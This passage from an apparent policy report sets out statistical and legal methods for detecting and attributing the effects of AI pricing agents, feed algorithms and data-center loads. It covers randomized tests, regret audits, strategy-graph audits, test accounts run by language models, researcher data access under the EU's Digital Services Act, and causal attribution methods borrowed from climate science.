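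Cryptographers face a similar choice and generally keep only the key secret. Bash and colleagues likewise let the warden know how the sender builds the codebook, but not which codebook the sender uses. A regulator could publish its method, thresholds and error rates but keep secret which days or cities it will examine. It could release its list of days or cities afterward, so that others could repeat the analysis, and draw a new list for the next round.

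Saad and Ting describe their method and list their marker words, but they do not publish the probability that any particular paper is AI-assisted, because they designed the method to estimate how much of the literature is AI-assisted, not to judge individual authors.

A secret marker may still be useful for deciding where to look first, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. If a regulator penalizes a firm because of a marker, the firm should be able to examine it, and the marker will probably then become public.

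### Tests that don't need a secret marker

The simplest safeguard is to measure on random days that nobody knows in advance, so that polluters can't clean up only on those days. The Environmental Protection Agency chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would have cost more to administer. Another safeguard is a sensor that the people being observed don't control, such as the satellite.

A more powerful approach is to change the environment at random and see which agents respond. Suppose a booking website sorts cars by total price in 200 of 400 city-weeks, chosen at random. This sorting makes customers more sensitive to price, so agents that pursue margins should lower their prices there, while agents with fixed rules should not. The test works even if the firms know about it, because an agent that ignored the change would give up some of the margin it was meant to earn.

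If weekly prices vary by 5%, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 0.5%, so the test reliably finds a response of about 1.2%. That is twice the detection limit for a constant push on all 400 city-weeks, because the analyst has to compare two halves of the data. But if the website randomizes within each week, a nationwide fuel shock affects both groups and largely cancels out.

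Random assignment also reduces the need for a model of ordinary variability. The analyst can reshuffle the 200 labels within each week thousands of times and rank the real difference among those the reshuffles produce, as Bertrand and colleagues recommend doing with placebo laws. This test fails if the sorting in one city affects prices in another city or in the next week.

The test can detect a response only if the agents can learn about the change before the test ends, so the website might have to keep the sorting in place until vendors have retrained the agents. Human pricing staff would also respond to the change. Randomized holdouts, in which some cities go without the agents, could separate the two responses, but they require the cooperation of whoever runs the software.

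## What data each kind of test needs

Few analysts can switch an AI system on and off at random. The other tests they can run depend on what they have access to, which may range from a published index to a working copy of a firm's pricing agent.

### Outcomes, dates and identities

An analyst who has only outcome data can test whether something changed but not why, even if the data is detailed. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's public r/popular feed every two minutes for 11 months and analyzed 10,000 of those posts. Other things being equal, a post with twice as many recent votes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, but a post with twice the total score had 48% lower odds. The second result is strange for a popularity feed, and Chan and colleagues suspect an influence that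 they couldn't observe.

Interrupted time series and difference-in-differences need accurate records of when AI systems were deployed. If a rental firm switched on its agents three weeks before the recorded date, an analyst who compares the ten weeks before that date with the ten weeks after it will count three weeks with agents as weeks without them, and will find only 70% of the true effect. The records should also include the dates of updates, because retraining can change an agent's fingerprint.

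If each firm also has a permanent code, the analyst can follow the same firms through the change and compare them with firms that never adopted the software. With codes for owners and software providers, the analyst can examine whose profits a price protects, as in the study of Australian batteries.

### Auditing a seller's logs

A seller's own logs allow a test of whether it is competing. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose an audit that measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by replacing each price it charged with a better one. Suppose each one-day rental costs a firm €20. When the firm charges €50, 40% of customers book, so it earns 30 × 0.4 = €12 per customer. At €40, 70% would have booked, and it would have earned 20 × 0.7 = €14. If the firm charges €50 half the time and could not improve on its other prices,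 its regret is €1 per customer. As in Chassang and colleagues' auction screen, regret that persists is a warning sign.

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the sales at that price and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what sales would have been at other prices. If the algorithm charges €40 in one round out of ten, the auditor counts each sale at €40 ten times. For a price the algorithm never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales the data allow, which are those at the next lower price it did try. A competitive firm can therefore fail the test because its logs contain too little information.

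Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit's error rate is at most α if the number of rounds is at least

2 × log(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of price levels, P is the highest price, r is the permitted regret and π is the lowest probability the algorithm gives to any price it uses. A firm with regret of at most r then passes with probability 1 − α or more, and a firm with regret of at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability. Both figures use the pessimistic assumption about untried prices. There is no guarantee for firms between r and 2r.

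With ten price levels, permitted regret of 5% of the highest price, a π of 10% and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 80 million rounds. An agent that set a new price every minute would take about 150 years to produce them. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

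The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. In a million-round simulation, two learning algorithms usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, an auditor who considered a cost of 0.3 plausible would have passed this seller. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring outside vendors' software to log the costs sellers enter.

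A seller whose software simply prices badly would also fail the test. They consider this a minor problem because good software is easy to find, but it may matter more for language models.

### Asking a pricing policy what it would do

An auditor who can query the software may not need costs, sales or past prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a method in which the auditor takes frozen copies of two firms' pricing policies and asks what each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. With 15 price levels, there are 225 pairs. Each pair leads to exactly one next pair, so the auditor can draw the answers as arrows between pairs. From any starting pair, the arrows eventually lead to a single pair that repeats or to a cycle of several pairs.

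When firms compete, many pairs of prices lead directly to the final pair. After a price cut, colluding firms both charge low prices before they return to the high one. In a collusive example with three price levels, all eight routes to the final high price start from or pass through a single pair of low prices, while the competitive example has no such bottleneck.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested this on 1,800 pairs of policies that simulated firms had learned by trial and reward. They compared the maps with an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. The index had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of routes through the worst bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of pairs that lead directly to the final one. The number of routes therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index. With a different learning algorithm, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.41.

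The results are encouraging, but the method has no cutoff yet, so it has no false-positive rate or power. The paper describes it as a screen that could show an authority where to look. The method misses firms that respond to a price cut by competing forever, because their maps look competitive. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classed as competitive were of this kind, though learning algorithms rarely produced them.

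The number of questions also grows quickly. Five firms with 15 price levels have 759,375 combinations of previous prices, and about 577 billion if they remember two rounds. The method requires frozen policies that always give the same answer to the same question, so it doesn't yet apply to agents that keep learning or choose prices at random. The auditor also has to verify that the copy is the software the firm actually uses.

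### AI agents as test users

Auditors can query a social network without its cooperation by opening accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas from census and survey data and gave each one 80 accounts. The language model GPT-4o read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

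Each account was scheduled to browse two feeds four times a day. X's algorithm fills the "For You" feed, while the "Following" feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, so it serves as the baseline. Amplification is the share of a kind of post in the For You feed divided by its share in the Following feed, minus 1. For example, toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and about 5.4% of the For You feed, an amplification of 39%.

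| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification in For You feed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 9.1% to 19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 15.8% to 31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to 2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 14.4% to 69.7% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | 23.7% to 41.6% |

The averages don't show the large differences between users. The algorithm amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning personas but had no detectable effect on them for right-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both groups, which suggests it was doing something other than showing users posts they agree with.

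For some accounts in each persona, the researchers also changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer, while GPT-4o kept playing the same character. Two of the 18 average effects were significant at the 5% level, but neither was after correction for multiple testing. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. X's algorithm therefore seems to respond to these details, but in different directions for different personas.

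The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone. All the accounts were new, and an election is an unusual time. The 200,000 views came from only 14 personas, too few to represent X's users well. The audit provides good evidence of what X showed these accounts, but no evidence that anyone at X had selected for right-leaning posts. Morosini and colleagues note that such patterns often emerge from a system's objectives without appearing in its code.

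### Randomized holdouts

Randomized holdouts support the strongest claims about effects because chance alone decides who goes without the AI system. Fuel shocks, elections and management quality therefore affect both groups equally on average, and any difference between the groups comes from the system or from luck. The analyst can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

Small effects require large groups. If outcomes have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two groups of n units has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect d in a two-sided 5% test, d has to be 2.8 standard errors, so each group needs

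n = 2 × 2.8² × s²/d², or about 16 s²/d².

Detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations therefore requires 16/0.0004 = 40,000 units in each group. A platform with many millions of users needs to hold out only about 20,000, because the average of the much larger group has almost no noise.

The formula gives the number of independent units needed, but users who influence one another are not independent. If the platform assigns users in groups of 50 friends whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, it needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many users, or about 138,000 in each arm of the experiment.

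Spillovers can also bias the result. Suppose software helps half of the rental firms in a city gain five bookings a day each, all taken from the other half. The two groups then differ by ten bookings a day per firm, twice what each software user gained, although total bookings have not changed.

Other spillovers can hide an effect entirely. In small German gasoline markets, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. If a regulator had randomly switched it off at one station in every two-station market, margins would presumably have stayed low at both. The regulator would have found no difference between the two stations and might have concluded that the software was harmless.

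Switching the software off in whole markets avoids both problems, but there are far fewer markets than firms. With the software off in half of 400 cities, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is about 0.28 standard deviations of the city averages. Alternating the software on and off within each city provides more comparisons, as long as the effect of one period does not carry over into the next.

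### Who holds the data

Platforms run such experiments constantly, but outsiders rarely see the results. Simpler data has also become harder to get. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce found that significant barriers remain (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

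The most ambitious remedy is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or consumer protection. Researchers apply to the platform for public data. To get non-public data, they have to belong to a research institution and apply to a national regulator, usually the Irish one, which should respond within 80 working days. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, non-public data can include personalized recommendation histories and internal documents. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) add that platforms should provide changelogs for the data they share, which could supply some of the missing dates.

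Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since late October 2025. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team recounts applying for TikTok data on the first day. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, but the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of independence from commercial interests. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

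In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT and Reddit to the list of services the law covers, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Researchers could in principle request records from both companies about the fall in Reddit citations that month, if they can present the fall as a systemic risk. Booking.com is also on the list, but the law does not cover pricing software vendors or power grid operators.

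Financial regulators have far better data. The US Consolidated Audit Trail records orders, changes, cancellations and trades in stocks and options, with a code for each customer. Academics can't access it. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring brokers to supply most individual customers' names and addresses, so regulators may have to ask the broker who is behind a code. A customer code doesn't show what kind of software chose a trade. European transaction reports are more useful here because they include a field for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

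There seems to be no general duty to log or report what AI agents do in markets or news feeds. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity and water. The Act's list of high-risk systems does not name pricing agents or feed rankings. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

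### Privacy and trade secrets

Platforms objected to Article 40, arguing that their data are sensitive and researchers might mishandle them. Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell such data. Browsing histories still raise a real privacy concern, because they can reveal a person's health or politics even without a name attached. Researchers can analyze them in a secure environment that never releases the raw data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial interests may justify extra safeguards but not an automatic refusal.

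Pricing policies are commercially sensitive because a rival could use them. In a simple market, 225 answers from a firm's pricing software reveal its whole strategy. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's measures use only the shape of the policy, so a trusted third party could query the software and remove the prices before handing over the result. The auditor would then need market data to tell whether the final price was high. Publishing detailed prices in real time can also do harm, because agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment charged less when one of them saw less of its competitor's price history. Delaying publication or limiting access to regulators would reduce that risk.

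Deployment dates and average results from holdouts are the records that would help analysts most. They also have the weakest case for secrecy, because they reveal little about any person or how the software works.

### A minimum specification

The table lists roughly what data an investigator would need to test for an effect and then for selection in a car-rental market, on a social network and on a power grid with large data centers.

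| | Rental market | Social network | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Prices with all fees, and bookings, by firm, city and day | Views of each post, with its position in the feed | Voltage and current at each large site, 30 times a second, with faster recordings of disturbances |
| AI records | Dates when each firm started, retrained or stopped its agents, and their stated goals | Dates of all ranking changes, announced or not, and the share of users affected | Start and stop times of AI workloads and software updates, on the same clock as the meters |
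| Identities | Permanent codes for firms, owners and software providers | Permanent codes for publishers and anonymized users | Site, owner and backup-power settings |
| Other causes | Vehicle costs, fuel, taxes and demand | Numbers of users and posts, and major news events | Line outages, weather, and power measured after the backup batteries |
| Queries | Frozen copies of the agents, with logged costs and price probabilities | Permission to run test accounts | Frozen copies of control software, run in a grid simulator |
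| Randomization | Agents off in whole cities, chosen at random | About 40,000 independent users per group for a shift of 0.02 standard deviations | Randomly timed pauses in flexible computing work |

The records should start well before the AI system is deployed, so that the analyst can run placebo tests. The firm should also deposit time-stamped copies with a third party, since it might otherwise edit its logs after an investigation begins. Deployment dates are the most urgent to preserve. A regulator can commission test accounts or a holdout later, but if nobody records when the agents started, analysts will have to guess the date from the prices they are trying to explain.

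## How strong a claim the evidence can carry

An analyst who obtained all these records would still have to decide what to claim. "AI is pushing up rental prices" might mean only that prices rose after firms installed pricing agents, or that a vendor built its agents to raise prices. A court or regulator would treat those claims very differently.

### From a change to an intention

The table lists the possible claims from weakest to strongest. Each usually needs the evidence for the claims above it, plus more.

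| Claim | Additional evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The series changed | A record of ordinary variability | The rental index, 6% above trend |
| The change fits AI deployment | Independent deployment dates and a predicted direction | Preprint style after November 2022; Etsy listings after ChatGPT's release |
| AI systems as a class caused a stated share | A counterfactual baseline and checks on other causes | Korean abstracts; margins at German gas stations with pricing software |
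| A named system caused it | Records of who used which system, and an estimate of the outcome without it | News on Facebook's feed; Australian batteries with shared bidding software |
| That system was optimizing for it | Signs that it would act differently if the effect changed | Pricing agents in Tran and Yu's laboratory, which learned different responses to different rivals |
| Someone intended or concealed it | Documents, testimony or altered records | Meta's policy on political content, which was intended and mostly disclosed |

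Evidence does not always arrive in this order. Engineers traced a power oscillation in Virginia to one data center without learning whether AI was involved. The fall in Reddit citations happened in ChatGPT's own output, so the system is known, but the reason for it is not. An email could prove that a manager wanted higher prices even if no one had yet checked whether prices rose.

In the field cases, evidence of optimization or intention came from Meta and the software vendors, never from outcome data alone. An investigator who wants to claim either about a covert system will probably need documents or access to the system.

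### The probability that a cause was necessary

Claims about causes often concern a single event, such as one price spike. Climate scientists study the causes of individual heat waves and floods with event attribution, which compares an event's probability without a suspected cause (p0) to its probability with that cause (p1).

Suppose a two-year rise of at least 6% above trend would occur in 2% of cities without pricing agents and in 10% of the same cities with them. Out of 1,000 cities, 20 would see the rise anyway, and the agents would add another 80. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, take three measures from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

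- The probability of necessary causation is 1 − p0/p1 = 0.80. Of the 100 cities that have agents and see the rise, 80 would not have seen it without them.
- The probability of sufficient causation is 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = 0.08. Of the 980 cities that would otherwise escape the rise, agents would bring it to 80.
- The probability of necessary and sufficient causation is p1 − p0 = 0.08, or 80 of all 1,000 cities.

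Hannart and Naveau argue that a judge usually needs the probability of necessary causation, because the judge is asking what caused something that has already happened. The probability of sufficient causation matters more to a policymaker deciding what to do about future events. The same agents could therefore be the probable cause of one city's price rise and still be unlikely to cause one in the next city that adopts them.

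These formulas depend on an accurate p0. If p0 is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the probability of necessary causation falls from 0.80 to 0.50. For the rental index, the 2% came from a standard deviation of 3%, and a standard deviation of 3.65% would make it 5%. Ten two-year stretches are too few to tell which is right, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.1% to 5.5%. If p1 stays at 0.10, the probability of necessary causation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.98 within that interval.

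The formulas also assume that the cause is exogenous, meaning that nothing else drives both the cause and the event. Firms might install agents mainly in booming cities, where prices would have risen anyway. An analyst who took p0 from quieter cities would then wrongly attribute those price rises to the agents.

The 0.80 also assumes that agents never prevent a price rise. Some pricing software does lower prices, as the online sellers' repricing tools did at first. If agents had prevented all 20 of the original rises, they would be responsible for all 100 that occurred. If this is the only assumption that fails, 0.80 is a minimum.

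Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, also assume there are no spillovers, which rental firms would cause if they moved cars between cities.

### The choice of event

The result also depends on what counts as the event. Suppose agents add exactly 2 percentage points to the two-year change in every city, and changes would otherwise have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table shows the probabilities of causation if changes follow a normal distribution and if they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values.

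| Event: index above trend by at least | Necessary, normal | Sufficient, normal | Necessary, more extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 6% | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| 9% | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The agents have the same effect in every row. Under the normal distribution, an analyst can strengthen the case against them by defining the event as a rise of 9%, and a vendor can weaken it by defining the event as any rise at all. Under the other distribution, the case is weaker at 9% than at 6%, because very large rises happen fairly often without the agents.

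Kiriliouk and Naveau (2019), in *Climate Extreme Event Attribution Using Multivariate Peaks-over-Thresholds Modeling and Counterfactual Theory*, similarly found that the probability of necessary causation approached 1 as events became more extreme with normal distributions, but leveled off below 1 with a heavier-tailed distribution. Market prices often jump, so an analyst should not assume that an extreme event makes a strong case.

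Hannart and Naveau propose choosing the threshold that gives the highest probability of necessary and sufficient causation. For global warming, that probability was 0.95. For a 2013 heat wave in Argentina, it would have been only 0.35, and the threshold would have been a temperature too ordinary to count as a heat wave. The rule at least removes the analyst's discretion, as would naming the threshold before looking at the data.

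### Was it more likely, or was it worse?

Risk-based attribution estimates p0 and p1 for a class of events. The storyline approach takes one event as given and examines how a cause altered it.

The two can seem to contradict each other. *Severe Weather Event Attribution* (Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd, 2019) discusses one such case, a 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. The meteorologist Martin Hoerling and colleagues found that climate change had not made the flood more likely and might have made it less likely. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth and colleagues took the storm's winds as given and concluded that warming had made the rain heavier, since air holds about 7% more moisture for each degree of warming. Both findings could be right if warming makes such storms rarer but wetter.

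Supporters of risk-based attribution, including the climate scientist Peter Stott, object that a storyline analysis will always show some human influence, even when natural variability mattered far more. A false attribution could also lead people to spend money preparing for the wrong disasters. Theodore Shepherd, who helped develop the storyline approach, argues that climate models simulate winds poorly. A risk-based study that accounts for this uncertainty will often report no detectable effect, which people may mistake for evidence that there was none.

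Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, warn that storylines may overstate the human contribution and risk-based methods may understate it. They argue that neither approach is right in itself, because society may worry more about overstating harm in one context and about understating it in another. The same seems true for AI. A regulator about to fine a firm should worry most about a false accusation, whereas a grid operator deciding whether to keep extra power in reserve has more to fear from a missed threat.

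A storyline for the rental market might start with a week when a fuel shock raised prices. The analyst would feed that week's data to a frozen copy of a firm's agent and to the pricing rule the firm's staff used before. If the agent raises prices by 12% and the old rule by 9%, the agent made that firm's increase 3 points larger. But the data include rivals' prices, which might have been different if the firm had kept its old rule. Engineers could do better with the Virginia load loss of July 2024, by taking the line fault as given and simulating a grid on which the data centers stayed connected. In both cases, the investigator has to know which system to examine, so a storyline can't discover a covert one.

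Claims about single events are also fragile when they rest on statistical models instead of physics. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, trained five machine-learning models to predict when a California wildfire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day, then reran them on the same days with pre-industrial temperatures. The models were about equally accurate, but on 42% of the days with extreme growth they gave conflicting results on whether warming had raised or lowered the risk. In aggregate, the results from every model showed that warming had raised the risk, by 22–40%.

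Chou and colleagues warn that each side in a lawsuit could pick the model that suits it. They recommend relying on aggregate estimates. Market analysts usually have only statistical models, so a claim about hundreds of price spikes is likely to be much safer than a claim about one.

### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst can give a precise number and still have good reason to distrust the method that produced it. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) therefore sets out separate scales for likelihood and confidence.

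Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33–66%. Authors are not supposed to use the last term to mean that they don't know how likely something is.

Authors rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high", and this rating is not a probability. They base it on the evidence, rated limited, medium or robust, and on the degree of agreement, rated low, medium or high. They should give a likelihood for an outcome only if their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level.

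A statement about Korean journal abstracts in this form might read:

> The share of abstracts containing at least one of 47 style words was very likely (at least 90% probability) 28 to 38 percentage points higher in 2026 than earlier trends implied. Authors' use of language models caused most of this increase (medium confidence; robust evidence, medium agreement).

The range is Lee's 95% interval of 30.8 to 35.4 points, widened on each side by 2.9 points, the largest error in the placebo tests at that distance. The claim about the cause gets only medium confidence because changes in topic, or authors imitating AI style, may explain part of the rise. Another assessor could reasonably choose a different level. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* criticizes confidence statements for often resting on expert judgment instead of a process that others can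 repeat.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to judge a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that rental prices rose and, if they did, 80% sure that AI agents were the main cause. If AI agents were the main cause, the analyst is 70% sure that a particular vendor's agents were responsible. If that vendor's agents were responsible, the analyst is 60% sure that they were optimizing for the rise. The probability that the vendor's agents were responsible is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 53%. The probability that they were also optimizing for the rise is 32%, so that claim is probably false even though each step was more likely than not given the previous ones.

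### What counts as proof in court

Civil courts in the United States and Britain generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (2021) that scientists who insist on 90% or 95% certainty can cause injured people to lose cases they should win. In a study they cite, Knutson and colleagues applied the usual scientific standard and had low confidence that humans had affected tropical cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they asked instead what was more likely than not, 10 of the 11 researchers thought the strongest cyclones had detectably intensified worldwide, and 8 thought human activity had contributed.

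American plaintiffs have met the legal standard by showing that the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk of harm. This matches the formula for the probability of necessary causation, which exceeds 0.50 when p1 is more than twice p0. For the rental agents, this probability is well above 0.50 if p0 is 0.02 but only reaches 0.50 if p0 is 0.05. An alarm from the regulator's test of 10,000 price series was correct only about 14% of the time, so an alarm alone would fall far short of the legal standard.

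Lloyd and colleagues accept that a lower standard of proof produces more false attributions. They suggest that scientists report what the evidence supports at each standard. This would work well for AI attribution too, since regulators, courts and engineers need different levels of proof.

### From emissions to a named company

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, traced economic losses to individual fossil fuel companies. They simulated the global climate about 1,000 times with all known emissions, then again without one company's. They estimated how much the difference in global temperature changed the heat of each region's five hottest days a year, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

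By their estimate, Chevron's emissions, including those from burning the fuel it sold, account for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020. The resulting heat cost the world economy $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 to $3.57 trillion. Estimates for single events are less certain. For the 2010 Russian heat wave, the economic effect attributed to Chevron ranges from a gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion.

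Some of the choices are legal, such as when to start the count. A company responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990. Callahan and Mankin consider the scientific case for liability settled, but they do not predict that liability claims will win in court.

A German case tested a similar argument. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE over the risk that a glacial lake would flood his family's home. He wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, later put at 0.38%. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, reasoning that the flood risk would exist even without RWE's emissions, according to the law firm Ashurst.

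On 28 May 2025, a higher court in Hamm also ruled against Lliuya, but on different grounds. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the judges accepted expert evidence that the chance of a flood threatening the house within 30 years was only about 1%. They still reasoned that large emitters can in principle be liable. They said a court should compare RWE's share with those of other emitters, and that on this comparison it was not too small to matter. They also held that RWE could have known about the harm since the mid-1960s.

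Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that this reasoning is not binding. The court also never assessed the climate attribution science, according to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), because the claim had already failed on the flood risk. The ruling therefore shows that German judges may accept this kind of causal chain, but not that a court has found the evidence for one sufficient.

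Schirmer (2025) argues in *Climate Liability after Lliuya v RWE* that it would have. Published research gives a probability above 95% that humans caused the local warming, and above 99% that climate change caused the glacier's retreat. German civil law requires practical certainty, which allows some doubt.

### Links that AI lacks

A similar chain for a pricing vendor would run from the firms that use its agents, through the prices those agents set, to market prices and customers' losses. The last link is easier to establish than in climate science. If agents raised the price of a million rental days by €2 each, customers paid €2 million more for them.

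The earlier links are much weaker. Callahan and Mankin began with a public database of company emissions, built from production records. No comparable register shows who uses which pricing agents.

AI pressure also has no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, so every emitter has contributed to any harm that a court attributes to climate change. Schirmer's argument for dividing liability by share depends on this. Two pricing agents, by contrast, may push prices in opposite directions, and an agent in one city may have no effect on prices in another.

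Dividing the blame is hard even within one market. In German markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Taking the software away from either station would remove the whole increase, so by that test each would be responsible for 100% of it. A court could split the increase equally, but it would need a legal reason, because the data don't support one split over another. Losses from emissions are easier to divide. In Callahan and Mankin's results, each extra percentage point of past emissions adds about $834 billion in losses, so companies' shares roughly add up to the total.

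Removing one company from the calculation also means deciding what would have replaced it. Callahan and Mankin assume that no other company would have sold the oil in Chevron's place. For a pricing vendor, the same assumption would mean that its customers went back to human staff. If they would have bought a rival's nearly identical agents instead, prices might have been just as high without the vendor.

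Attribution is also harder when a harm has several causes. When climate change harms people, factors such as infrastructure and medical care can matter at least as much, according to *Approaches, challenges, and applications of climate change impact attribution* (Undorf, Dimitrova and colleagues). In *Juliana v. United States*, a climate lawsuit by 21 young Americans, the government's expert argued that scientists couldn't separate the effects of climate change from those of such local factors. Lloyd and Shepherd (2021) reply in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* that these factors contribute to the harm but do not confound the analysis, because they do not cause climate change. The court dismissed the case on other grounds and never settled the point. A pricing vendor could make the government's argument with more force, because an economic boom can both lead firms to buy pricing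 agents and raise prices by itself.

The study of Australian batteries comes closest to a complete chain of evidence, but it could not show what the providers had designed their software to do. Because greenhouse gases do not pursue goals, climate science has no method for establishing what a system was designed to do.
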